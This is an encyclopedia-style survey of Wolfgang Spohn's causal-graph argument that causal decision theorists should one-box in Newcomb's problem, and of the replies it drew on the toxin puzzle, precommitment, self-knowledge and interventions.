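# Criticism and reception of Wolfgang Spohn's case for one-boxing causal decision theory

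## Spohn's argument and the replies it drew

Wolfgang Spohn argued in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Nearly all of them, including Spohn since 1976, had recommended taking two. His argument relies on the idea that a rational agent's decision can cause both the act and somebody else's prediction of it. Few philosophers answered the argument directly, and those who did were mostly sympathetic.

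### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You stand before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast what you would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all of this when you choose.

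| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Decision theorists call such an option dominant because it does better whatever the state of the world. But the predictor is rarely wrong, so nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000.

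Two theories of rational choice developed around this conflict. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you evaluate an act by what it is likely to cause. Your choice cannot change a forecast the predictor has already made, so a causal decision theorist ordinarily takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you evaluate an act by the outcomes you should expect if you do it, whether or not the act causes them. One-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is there, so on the usual reading of EDT it is the better choice.

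Two-boxers have long faced a taunt that the philosopher David Lewis used as the title of a 1981 paper: if you're so smart, "why ain'cha rich?" They usually answer that the game rewards irrationality and that a rational person can do nothing about it. Spohn accepted this answer for decades, but in 2012 he wrote that it "sounds self-pitying to me and just wrong", and he looked for a way to get the million without giving up CDT.

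### Graphs, common causes and screening off

Spohn presents his argument in causal graphs before he proves anything. Each node stands for a variable, such as which boxes you take. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Ordinarily, the arrows run forward in time and never form a loop.

These graphs also carry information about probability. When air pressure drops, the needle of a barometer falls and a storm becomes likely. Neither the needle nor the storm causes the other, but they are correlated because they share a common cause, the drop in pressure. If you already know the air pressure, you learn nothing more about the storm by looking at the needle. In symbols, p(storm | needle, pressure) = p(storm | pressure). Philosophers call this screening off, which means that the correlation between two variables disappears once you know the value of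 a third. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed the general principle that when two things are correlated and neither causes the other, we should look for a common cause.

Causal decision theorists object to acting on mere evidence because, for example, forcing a barometer's needle up by hand will not keep a storm away. In a causal graph, this objection becomes the rule that you should treat your own act as a variable with no causes, because you are about to set it yourself. Spohn derives the rule from what he calls the "no probabilities for acts" principle, which says that an agent's probabilities for the acts now being decided play no part in the decision. A model without such probabilities cannot represent anything as making the act more or less likely, so no arrow can lead into the act. An act without causes in the graph correlates only with its effects.

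### How the argument runs

Let B be the action node (the variable for one- or two-boxing), P the prediction and M the money you end up with. The ordinary graph is then

B → M ← P

The act and the prediction both affect the money, but no arrow connects them to each other. P is therefore independent of B, and two-boxing is the better choice by dominance, however accurate the predictor has been.

Spohn next supposes that the right graph has one more arrow, from B to P. One-boxing would then be the obvious choice. Two-boxers generally agree that they would take one box if the act could cause the earlier prediction. But Spohn rules out backward causation as firmly as they do, so he has to explain what else the extra arrow could mean.

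He finds it by asking why the predictor is so good. Act and prediction are correlated and neither causes the other, so by Reichenbach's principle they have a common cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells had already taken this step in 1982. Eells supposed some unidentified earlier factor, X, which influences the prediction and also influences your state of mind. To draw this, one needs a node that the ordinary graph leaves out. Spohn calls it a decision node and writes it B\*: it stands for the beliefs and desires you bring to the choice, together with the intention they lead to, and it causes the act. (Much of the literature uses "decision node" for the act itself, which Spohn thinks has blurred the matter from the start.) Eells's picture is

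P ← X → B\* → B

and it still favours two-boxing. You know your own state of mind when you decide. Given B\*, the act carries no further information about X, and so none about P. The decision screens off the act from the prediction, and taking both boxes costs you nothing.

Spohn's change is small; he calls it "my shamefully simple suggestion". Drop the obscure factor X and let the decision itself be the common cause:

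P ← B\* → B

Every arrow here is causal and runs forward in time, provided that you had already decided before the predictor made the forecast. Spohn thinks that you could have, simply by being rational all along, and that the predictor presumably detected this. Deciding to one-box both brings about the act and makes the million likely. An agent who cares about consequences should therefore decide to one-box, and carries out that decision when the boxes appear.

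Spohn uses the term "reflexive decision model" for a causal model in which agents include their own decision nodes. The standard rule for maximising expected utility applies to ordinary models, which contain acts and events but no decision nodes. He therefore needs a way to convert reflexive models into ordinary ones, and most of the paper's technical work goes into this. His procedure, truncated reduction, first deletes the decision node B\* from the graph and joins its two effects, B and P, with an arrow, because they remain correlated. It then deletes any arrow that leads into the action node, since acts have no causes in an ordinary model.

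Spohn stipulates that the arrow runs from the act, B, to the prediction, P, even though the prediction comes first. If the arrow followed the order of events, the second stage would remove it and bring back the graph that favours two-boxing. He argues that the date of the prediction makes no difference to the causal structure. If the predictor had written the forecast after the act, with the same decision behind both, the arrow from B to P would survive, and Spohn sees no reason to treat an earlier forecast differently. This "shadow arrow" stands for the common cause that the reduction removed, much as someone who had never heard of air pressure might draw an arrow from the barometer to the storm.

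Spohn supports the step with three stories about smoking. In the first, which is true, smoking causes cancer, and you should not smoke. In the second, familiar from earlier debates, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Abstaining does not change the gene, so CDT lets you smoke. This is Eells's graph. In the third, the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that does not pass through smoking. The desire is then the common cause of smoking and cancer, and Spohn concludes that a rational person who knows the facts will not have the desire and so will not smoke. The comparison illustrates the shape of the graph well. It also shows how much control over desires the argument assumes, since few smokers can drop a desire on learning that it causes cancer.

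Spohn also offers the second story as evidence that he has not adopted EDT, because he still advises the carrier of the gene to smoke. On his view, evidence about things that the act does not cause matters only when the decision itself is the common cause.

### What the arrow is worth

Spohn makes the comparison with graphs alone and gives no figure for the predictor's accuracy. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) uses a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which makes the difference easy to see. Assume that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

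Without the arrow, the chance that the opaque box holds the million is some number q, the same whatever you do:

- one-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, whether q is 0.01 or 0.99. With the arrow, the chance of the million depends on the act:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

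One-boxing is now better by $979,000. The two options tie when a × 1,000,000 = (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, where a is the predictor's accuracy. This gives a = 0.5005, so one-boxing is better if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than chance.

The dispute therefore depends little on how good the predictor is. Almost any predictive skill is enough to justify one-boxing if the arrow belongs in the graph, but no amount is enough otherwise. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave the classic defence of two-boxing in 1978, held that their argument applies unchanged even to a perfect predictor.

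In Spohn's version, the 99% in the second calculation has to measure how strongly your decision influences the forecast. The predictor might owe part of its record to something else, such as asking whether you study philosophy, in which case your decision has less influence than the record suggests. With these payoffs, one-boxing is still the better choice as long as deciding to one-box, rather than to two-box, raises the chance of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But a good track record does not by itself establish that the decision has any influence.

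### Publication and reception

Spohn presented a first version of the argument in April 2003, at a conference in Irvine, California, for the 75th birthday of the philosopher Karel Lambert. The main idea appeared in print the same year in *Dependency equilibria and the causal structure of decision and game situations* (Spohn 2003). That paper was chiefly about games, and suggested that when two players' actions seem to depend on each other, they may only share a common cause. It also already applied reflexive models to Newcomb's problem. The full argument appeared online in the journal *Synthese* in October 2011 and in print in July 2012. Spohn has continued to work on the subject, with a July 2019 grant from the German Research Foundation for a project on reflexive decision and game theory listed in Spohn's curriculum vitae.

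Spohn's paper has drawn a modest response for one whose title promises to reverse thirty years of discussion. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 17 citing works in May 2026, the same number that PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, listed in January 2025. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists five. Judging by their titles, two concern Newcomb's problem or similar problems, and two concern deliberation, prediction and intervention. The fifth is about belief revision and presumably cites Spohn in passing. Elsewhere the paper appears as one entry in a long bibliography, such as a decision-theory reference list on PhilArchive.

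Poellinger is the only author known to have written a paper expressly as a reply to Spohn. In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013), Poellinger agrees that you should take one box but reaches that conclusion without reflexive graphs, by joining act and prediction with a non-causal link. Poellinger's doctoral thesis sets out the objections behind this approach, including a doubt about what the shadow arrow can stand for. Viger and colleagues propose what they call a friendly amendment, which makes Spohn's early decision the first stage of a longer decision process. They list about half a dozen earlier defenders of one-boxing but consider only Spohn's reasoning directly relevant to their own.

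In *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Muehlhauser (2012) pointed out that Spohn's graphs anticipate those of timeless decision theory, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed separately.

Neither Poellinger nor Viger and colleagues defend two-boxing, so their replies don't include the case a convinced two-boxer would make against Spohn. For that, one has to turn to work with other targets. Eells's argument from self-knowledge threatens Spohn's paper but predates it by thirty years. Arif Ahmed's 2014 book, which bears on what agents can know about their own decisions, attacks CDT in general.

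## Was the decision made before the prediction?

Spohn's argument works only if you had already decided by the time the predictor made the forecast. In Newcomb's problem as most people understand it, you stand in front of the boxes, learn the rules, and only then start to think. Spohn models the early decision on a different puzzle, which he finds even more convincing than Newcomb's problem.

### The toxin puzzle

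In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get paid, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money.

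Forming this intention is harder than it sounds. By tomorrow afternoon, when you would drink the toxin, the money will already be in your account or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know that tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because a person with that plan does not intend to drink. Kavka also rules out outside help, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that you cannot form the intention, or only with extreme difficulty, because in his view reasons for action constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs.

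Spohn lowers the reward to $10,000, moves the drinking to noon, and draws the puzzle in two ways. Let D stand for drinking, C for the scanner's reading and D\* for the decision. If you decide only when you face the glass, D\* causes D but not C. Suppose that the illness is as bad for you as losing s dollars. Drinking then leaves you s dollars worse off whatever the scanner found, so you should refuse. But if you decide before midnight, the decision affects both:

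C ← D\* → D

Deciding to drink is now worth 10,000 − s dollars and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. If s is less than 10,000, you should decide to drink, and at noon you empty the glass "without wasting any further thought".

This requires a strong sense of "being decided". For Spohn, someone who is decided intends to keep to the decision and refuse to reconsider it, and does not even think that they might reconsider. His example is a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later, for good reasons, no longer wants to. An observer can say that she decided twice, but she could not have seen it that way when she promised, because anyone who expects to decide again later has not yet decided.

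The example also shows that the definition allows someone to be fully decided and still change her mind, as the woman did. Somebody could likewise be fully decided at midnight, win the money, and put the glass down at noon, though they could not have planned to put it down.

Kavka mentions that a promise to oneself could help someone who takes pride in never breaking such promises, but he calls these people strange and stipulates that you are not one of them. Spohn's rational agent closely resembles such a person, so Kavka and Spohn seem to disagree about whether this steadfastness is a quirk of character or part of being rational. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, also tried to construct an agent who could get the money, and *Reasons to Intend*, a later paper, notes that much of the debate is about showing that the intention can be rational after all.

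### A commitment nobody remembers making

Spohn himself raises the objection that the billionaire asks for an early decision, while nobody in Newcomb's problem does. He answers that you may have decided earlier even if you start deliberating only in front of the boxes. Perhaps you were committed to one-boxing all along, and deliberation merely reveals it. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you may have long held without ever considering the question. He admits that such a commitment sounds strange and that "this may be the weak part of my account", though he insists that it is the only weak part.

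The polar bear comparison makes it believable that people have commitments they haven't noticed. But your belief about polar bears follows from other things you believe about polar bears and Africa, and a commitment to one-boxing would also have to follow from something. Spohn says it follows from your rationality, but that assumes one-boxing is rational, which is the point in dispute. Someone who had always followed standard CDT would have been just as firmly committed to two-boxing, and a good predictor could have noticed that too. Spohn can reply that his graph shows which commitment is better, but it shows this only for someone who can still choose between them. If you only discover your commitment in front of the boxes, the predictor has already made the prediction.

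The predictor also needs something to detect. Spohn writes that his whole argument depends on decisions having effects other than the acts they lead to, and notes that people reveal their intentions through gestures, facial expressions and emotions. This is plausible for someone who has made up their mind about a glass of toxin. It is less clear what a person's face could reveal about a question they have never considered, and in that case Spohn relies on the predictor having observed that the person is consistently rational.

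Some players will look for a standing commitment and find none. Spohn does not say what they should do, but his treatment of the toxin puzzle implies that they should take both boxes. On that treatment, someone who decides only in front of the glass should not drink, and the same reasoning applies to someone who really decides only in front of the boxes. His advice to one-box therefore doesn't cover everyone who faces the problem.

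### The decision as a golf swing

Viger and colleagues recommend the same choice as Spohn, but they want to avoid the strange idea that the player's decision was complete before the player had thought about it. In their version, a predictor called Cassandra interviews contestants before a game show and picks up signs of how each will choose. They say two-boxing would be rational if her record were just luck.

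They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together, both at any one moment and over time, and that a decision is rational only if the reasons for it fit with the rest. This coherence makes people predictable. Someone with left-wing views, for instance, will probably support gun registration. A contestant's state of mind at the interview influences both Cassandra's forecast and the eventual choice. The choice is therefore not independent of what is in the opaque box, although the usual argument for two-boxing assumes that it is.

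They compare this to a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, although the ball has already left the club by then and the follow-through does not affect it. The swing is one continuous movement, and a golfer can't hit the ball well with a swing that is going to end badly. A golfer with a sore shoulder who reasoned like a two-boxer would plan to stop once the ball was in the air, because following through could then only hurt the shoulder. This golfer would hit one bad shot after another, because the plan to stop would spoil the stroke. In the same way, a contestant who is going to take both boxes will not make the right impression on Cassandra.

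Viger and colleagues accept that two-boxing is right when the player's choice has no link to the interview. If a contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed plays instead, the friend should take both boxes and hope that the contestant was an unwavering one-boxer. They object that two-boxers would give the interviewed contestant the same advice.

Viger and colleagues also reject the two-boxer's claim that a winning one-boxer could have had another $1,000. They argue that this would require a committed one-boxer to grab both boxes at the last instant, against that person's entire psychological history, which would be irrational. A contestant whose history led to two-boxing would have shown signs of it at the interview, and the opaque box would almost certainly have been empty.

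This is the reasoning behind their friendly amendment. If Spohn's early decision is only the first stage of a longer process, the player doesn't have to finish deciding before the interview. They may think it over afterwards, and even change their mind several times.

### Can the player still change their mind?

The amendment runs into trouble with those changes of mind. Let S be the first stage, which Cassandra observes, and F the final choice:

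P ← S → F → B

S plays the same role here as the factor X in Eells's graph, and the result is the same. If F is still open, it cannot change what Cassandra saw in S, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever she predicted. Spohn placed the whole decision before the prediction to avoid this result.

Viger and colleagues would deny that F is open in this way. They describe a contestant who becomes sincerely convinced that they will one-box, reasons that Cassandra must be convinced too, and then takes both boxes. Cassandra almost always predicts such a change of mind, since she is wrong about only 1% of players.

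That is a fair inference from her record. But if S already determines F, including any changes of mind, then the player's decision was in effect made at the interview, and the amendment brings back the early decision it was meant to soften. Viger and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that the final choice doesn't put the million in the box but "reveals her nature", perhaps even to the player. The amendment is a better description than Spohn's single node of how people make up their minds, but if S does not determine F, the player can still choose, and two-boxing is still the better choice.

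The golf comparison hides this difficulty because a golfer has no time to make a fresh decision between hitting the ball and following through. Hours may pass between an interview and a choice, and in that time a contestant might be convinced by a new argument for two-boxing. If nothing at the interview indicated that this would happen, the contestant is in much the same position as the substitute player.

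Coherence over time doesn't favour one-boxing either, since a lifelong two-boxer acts coherently by taking both boxes. To recommend one-boxing, Viger and colleagues need a further principle, which they state openly: you should do whatever will reliably get you the most money. They suspect that few two-boxers would take the $1,000 if lifting the lid of its box nearly always opened a trap door under the million. They're probably right, but in that case lifting the lid causes the loss, so CDT also advises leaving the $1,000 alone.

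They also consider a predictor who made the forecast in the remote past. They reply that the common cause then lies in the remote past too, and only the very end of the causal chain belongs to the player's own decision process. But Spohn could one-box as a causal decision theorist because the common cause was part of the player's decision, which is no longer true in this case.

### Reasons to commit and reasons to follow through

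In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), the philosopher Simon Burgess argues that in both Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. He had already divided Newcomb's problem into two stages in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), arguing that you should commit yourself to one-boxing before the predictor has gathered the information for the forecast, but that two-boxing is the rational option afterwards. The 2012 paper appeared online in September 2010, about a year before Spohn's, and is not a reply to it, but it states the view that Spohn has to exclude. Burgess and Spohn agree about what to do before the prediction, but disagree about whether the reason to commit is still a reason when you make the choice.

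Two-boxers can accept that you should commit to one-boxing beforehand if you can. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who writes about CDT on his blog, calls this uncontroversial. He means binding yourself, so that your later self carries out the plan like an automaton, without making a decision. If Spohn's early decision binds you in this sense, his argument gives two-boxers little to disagree with. If it doesn't, you still have to decide whether to take one box or both when you see them.

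A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* objected that Spohn assumes, without argument, that true precommitment is possible. In the commenter's view, you can't force your later self to do anything, and a past commitment is more like advice from a close friend, which you are free to ignore. People often break resolutions out of weakness, but in these two puzzles breaking them seems instrumentally rational.

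As everyday evidence, Spohn says that he often goes to bed with a plan and simply carries it out the next morning, and that people choose their holidays months ahead. But the reasons for going on holiday usually still hold when the day comes, whereas by noon the reward no longer gives you any reason to drink the toxin.

Others in the LessWrong discussion replied that people do keep commitments, and that occasional failures are no more a problem for Spohn's theory than for any other theory of rational choice. One commenter argued that the toxin puzzle is inconsistent, because the scanner could work only if your state at midnight settled what you would do at noon. That goes too far, since Kavka's scanner only has to detect an intention, and he allows you to change your mind later.

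Another commenter offered a short program as proof that precommitment is possible. The program carries out any decision it has already stored for the situation and otherwise runs an ordinary decision theory. The objector agreed but had been talking about humans. The program is also of limited help to Spohn. If it has no stored decision about Newcomb's problem and its ordinary theory is standard CDT, it takes both boxes. To take only one, it needs a decision stored before the prediction, and a person who has never thought about the problem could have such a decision only through Spohn's unnoticed commitment.

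Spohn has since treated the theory of commitment as unfinished. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, the proposal for his later research project, he describes precommitment as letting others see early on that you are determined, and calls its theoretical treatment "a delicate affair". The University of Konstanz's page for the project adds that you also decide when to decide, and that the theory could "possibly" justify committing early. *Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025) continues this work with a decision rule for agents whose situation changes.

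In the proposal, he objects to theories that split an agent into stages with separate interests. A rational person, he argues, integrates their different points of view by judging some better than others. Learning usually improves your point of view, while forgetting or addiction makes it worse. This would explain why you should hold to a plan against a later craving. It is less obvious how it helps with the toxin puzzle. In Kavka's version, you know by the afternoon whether you have been paid, and you needn't have forgotten anything. Your later point of view therefore seems better, and from that point of view you have no reason to drink.

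## What agents can know about their own decisions

If a player decided before the predictor made the forecast, the player would presumably know what they had decided. Eells used this kind of self-knowledge to argue for two-boxing, and his argument seems to count against Spohn's graph as well as his own.

### The tickle defence

Eells's argument is a version of the tickle defence, which gets its name from the smoking gene example. A carrier of the gene would notice her desire to smoke, as a sort of tickle, and could take it as evidence that she has the gene. Lighting a cigarette would then give her no further evidence of the gene, so even an evidential decision theorist can allow her to smoke.

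In Newcomb's problem, your beliefs, desires and intention take the place of the tickle. Suppose that knowing them makes you 90% confident that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. On Eells's graph, you should remain 90% confident whichever option you take, so one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. If knowing them made you only 5% confident, the figures would be $50,000 and $51,000. EDT therefore favors two-boxing in both cases. Spohn finds this convincing for Eells's graph. He adds that recommending two-boxing can't be what defines CDT, since philosophers class Eells's theory as a version of EDT.

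### Does the same argument defeat Spohn's graph?

Spohn does not try Eells's argument on his own graph, P ← B\* → B, but his definitions make it easy to do so. The decision B\* is the only link between the act and the prediction, so it screens one off from the other. The agent also knows B\*. Spohn requires this of every reflexive decision model, in a condition that he takes from Eells and labels (SK), for self-knowledge. If δ₀ is the decision situation the agent is in at the time of deciding, then

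p(δ₀) = 1

Together with screening off, this gives

p(P | B) = p(P | B, δ₀) = p(P | δ₀) = p(P)

The middle step follows from screening off. The other two hold because you learn nothing from being told something you are already certain of. So the act carries no information about the prediction, just as in Eells's graph. Suppose you have decided to one-box and the predictor detects such decisions 99% of the time. Taking one box is then worth $990,000, and taking both, against your decision, is worth $991,000.

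Spohn also requires that a rational agent give probability zero to any act that is irrational in their situation. If two-boxing is such an act, p(P | two-boxing) is undefined, because the usual definition of conditional probability would divide by zero. With (SK) in place, the model therefore either ranks two-boxing higher or cannot compare the options.

Spohn avoids the problem by leaving (SK) out of the model that determines the choice. When he reduces the reflexive model to an ordinary one, δ₀, he removes the certainty about δ₀ and everything that follows from it, including the agent's probabilities for the act. The agent keeps their beliefs about what each decision would lead to. If the decision fixes the act, one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead, as in the earlier calculation with the shadow arrow. With (SK) restored, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead instead.

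Much therefore depends on whether Spohn may remove the agent's belief that they are in δ₀. He argues that δ₀ contains exactly what determines the best act, and that this belief has no effect on which act is best. That seems right for an agent who is still deciding, since they can't work out whether to decide on one box by starting from the fact that they have decided on it. It seems less right for an agent who decided long ago, because for them the decision is a fact like any other and the extra $1,000 is still available. Here Spohn has to rely on his strong sense of "being decided", which rules out raising the question again.

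Even if self-knowledge plays no part in the choice, Spohn can agree with Eells about Eells's graph without using the tickle defence. The factor X comes before the decision, so deciding differently would not change it, and an ordinary decision model ignores the causes of the act anyway. In Spohn's own graph, by contrast, the prediction is an effect of the decision.

### Motives and intentions

*Evidence, Decision and Causality* (Ahmed 2014) defends EDT and argues that beliefs about causes play no special role in rational decisions. Its index lists Eells but not Spohn, so the book is better treated as related work than as a reply. It is useful here because it separates cases where the tickle defence works from cases where it fails.

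According to Ahmed, the defence needs two premises. The first is that the gene, or whatever other factor worries the agent, influences the act only through the beliefs and desires the agent has before deciding. The second, which he calls transparency, is that the agent knows those beliefs and desires well enough that the act gives no new evidence about that factor. He thinks both premises hold in realistic medical cases, so EDT and CDT both permit the carrier to smoke.

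In a series of blog posts on the book, Schwarz notes that the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts are versions of the Prisoners' Dilemma. In Ahmed's version, two people each have $1,000 in front of them, and each gets $1,000,000 only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. If you think the other person reasons much as you do, your own choice is evidence about theirs. You can't get this evidence beforehand by examining your desires, because the similarity may lie in how the two of you reason from them. Ahmed calculates that an evidential decision theorist does better to leave the $1,000 once the chance that the two choices match exceeds 50.05%, the same threshold as for the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem.

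Ahmed's premises raise an awkward question about what exactly Spohn's predictor detects. Spohn's B\* combines your beliefs and desires with the intention they lead to. Suppose we pull these apart, writing K for the beliefs and desires and I for the intention. If the predictor responds to K, the graph is

P ← K → I → B

This is Eells's graph again, with K in the place of X. You have K before you decide, you can know it, and no decision will change it, so you should take both boxes. Spohn needs the other arrangement, in which the predictor responds to I:

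K → I → B, with I → P

Here forming the intention to one-box makes the million likely.

The toxin puzzle clearly has this second structure, because Kavka's scanner detects an intention. Newcomb's problem is less clear. Spohn suggests that the predictor observes your "consistent and continuous rationality", which sounds more like K. His formal definition of δ₀ doesn't settle the question, since it includes probabilities and utilities but no separate entry for an intention. He could answer that K settles I in a perfectly rational agent, so it doesn't matter which the predictor reads. But then the player doesn't choose what the predictor responds to, because they already have it and only discover what it is by deliberating.

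Ahmed can avoid this question. His main argument for one-boxing is that everybody agrees it has a higher expected return, so CDT commits its followers to an option that will foreseeably do worse. The argument requires only that one-boxing is still good evidence for the million given everything you know, regardless of when you decided or what the predictor looked at. A player who looks for a standing commitment and finds none should therefore one-box too, whereas Spohn has no such advice for them. However, Ahmed is content to give up CDT, and Spohn isn't.

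The two approaches also disagree about some cases. Ahmed would take both boxes if both were transparent, because once you can see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. By the same reasoning, an evidential decision theorist should refuse Kavka's toxin once the bank has confirmed the payment. Someone who had decided early, in Spohn's sense, would drink it.

### Predicting your own choice

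EDT recommends one-boxing only if you may treat your own choice as evidence about the past. Schwarz points out in *A dutch book against CDT?* that if deliberating agents had to regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past, even EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Ahmed discusses whether agents may treat their choices as evidence in the last chapter of his book, and much of it concerns what he calls the Ramsey Thesis.

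The best argument that Ahmed finds for independence concerns a gambling addict. According to this argument, asking what you will do while you are deliberating amounts to asking what you should do. An addict's record of giving in is no reason to gamble, so it should have no bearing on what the addict will do either. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be unaffected by the record. Schwarz isn't sure about this reply but also rejects the independence requirement. You normally begin deliberating with some idea of what you will do, based partly on your past. If you don't fully trust your rationality, you may even finish deliberating with the expectation that you will do something other than what you think you should.

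Spohn accepts independence from the past except for things that the decision has caused. This view rests on the no-probabilities-for-acts principle, which he has defended since 1977. The philosopher Isaac Levi supports the principle under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One argument for the principle relies on betting. Frank Ramsey, who developed the modern theory of subjective probability in the 1920s, measured how strongly people believe something by the bets they are willing to take. Suppose someone tries to measure how likely you think you are to take one box by selling you a $30 ticket that pays $100 if you do. You can buy the ticket and then take one box to collect the $100, so your purchase shows something about what you want but nothing about how confident you were beforehand.

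Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, accept this argument when belief is measured in Ramsey's way, but they think it is trivially easy to define agents for whom it fails. Their example is a person with a digital assistant that uses past purchases and restaurant bookings to estimate what its owner will do. If the assistant counts as part of the agent, the agent has probabilities for the acts it is now deciding on. Wlodek Rabinowicz had already argued in 2002 that the betting argument proves too little. If offering a bet changes how likely the act is, bets are a poor way to measure that probability, but the probability may still exist. Alan Hájek attacked the principle again in 2016, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*.

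In his 2012 paper, Spohn concedes a good deal to such critics. He agrees that people can predict their own future actions, such as brushing their teeth tonight, but he thinks such a prediction is really a prediction of how they will decide. If you know that you will never hike through a certain gorge because you are too frightened, decision theory treats your staying away as a fact to take into account, not as an action. In a reflexive model, the agent even has probabilities for the present act, and only the ordinary model derived from it leaves them out.

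Some causal decision theorists give self-prediction a larger role. Schwarz discusses an example of Ahmed's in which you can press a button. Pressing it costs you $1 if a predictor predicted that you would press, and wins you $1 if the predictor predicted that you wouldn't. Afterwards you can bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. You trust the predictor, so you expect to take the bet.

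| | Predictor foresaw pressing | Predictor foresaw not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| You press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| You don't press, and bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |

Ahmed argues that if you think the predictor probably foresaw pressing, CDT tells you to press and accept a guaranteed loss. Schwarz answers that you shouldn't keep believing this. You may start out 70% confident that the predictor foresaw pressing, but as you realize that not pressing is the better choice, you become confident that you won't press and that the predictor foresaw that you wouldn't. You end up not pressing and expect to win $0.50.

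So a causal decision theorist can use self-prediction in a choice without adopting Spohn's graph, but doing so doesn't lead to one-boxing. In the button case, the better option depends on what you think the predictor foresaw, whereas in Newcomb's problem two-boxing dominates unless Spohn's arrow belongs in the graph.

### Choosing the act or choosing the decision

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist and one of the principle's best-known opponents, is closer to Spohn than this suggests. As Liu and Price explain, Joyce distinguishes an agent's decision from the resulting act, much as Spohn distinguishes B\* from B, and assigns probabilities to both. He needs these probabilities to describe how an agent's decisions cause their acts. But he agrees that they play no part in judging which act is best, since "I'll probably do it, so I should do it" is always a bad argument.

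Joyce also holds that a free agent may ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do while deliberating. Liu and Price think Levi would agree, and that he and Joyce disagree mainly about words. Joyce treats a growing intention as a kind of belief that makes itself true, while Ramsey and Levi would not call it a belief. In their explanation, Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather, not into your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are going to do, you consider the reasons for doing it, and you know what you will do because you have chosen it.

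Liu and Price cite Spohn's 2012 paper only in a note on the betting argument, but their conclusion supports him on (SK). If even Joyce lets deliberating agents set aside evidence about what they will do, Spohn can hardly be wrong to leave such knowledge out of the choice.

The same literature also raises a difficulty for Spohn. Liu and Price quote Price's earlier remark that agents treat free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. On Spohn's graph, the prediction is an effect of deciding to take one box, but not of actually taking it. Two people can therefore accept the graph and still disagree about what to do, depending on whether they think a free agent chooses B or B\*.

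Researchers who work with causal graphs describe this as a question about interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting it directly, overriding its usual causes. If you intervene on B, you cut the arrow from B\* to B and leave the prediction as it was, so you should take both boxes. If you intervene on B\*, both arrows from it remain, so you should decide to take one box.

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between CDT and EDT comes down to whether agents think of themselves as intervening. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* (2019) sums up their view as a single rule, that agents should maximise conditional expected utility. Under this rule, agents follow CDT's advice if they represent themselves as intervening and EDT's if they don't. Glymour and Meek do not say which agents are right. Stern objects that agents can fail to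 intervene in different ways and can reasonably be unsure whether they are intervening.

Even slight uncertainty about whether you are intervening could matter in Newcomb's problem. As a rough illustration, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 if you are intervening on the act, and one-boxing is better by $979,000 if you aren't. If you weight these results by their probabilities, one-boxing has the higher average once the chance that you are not intervening exceeds about one in a thousand. This kind of average may not be the right method, though, because Stern argues that the most natural way of extending Glymour and Meek's rule to such cases fails. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* proposes a more general theory and lists both Spohn's paper and Eells's book among its references.

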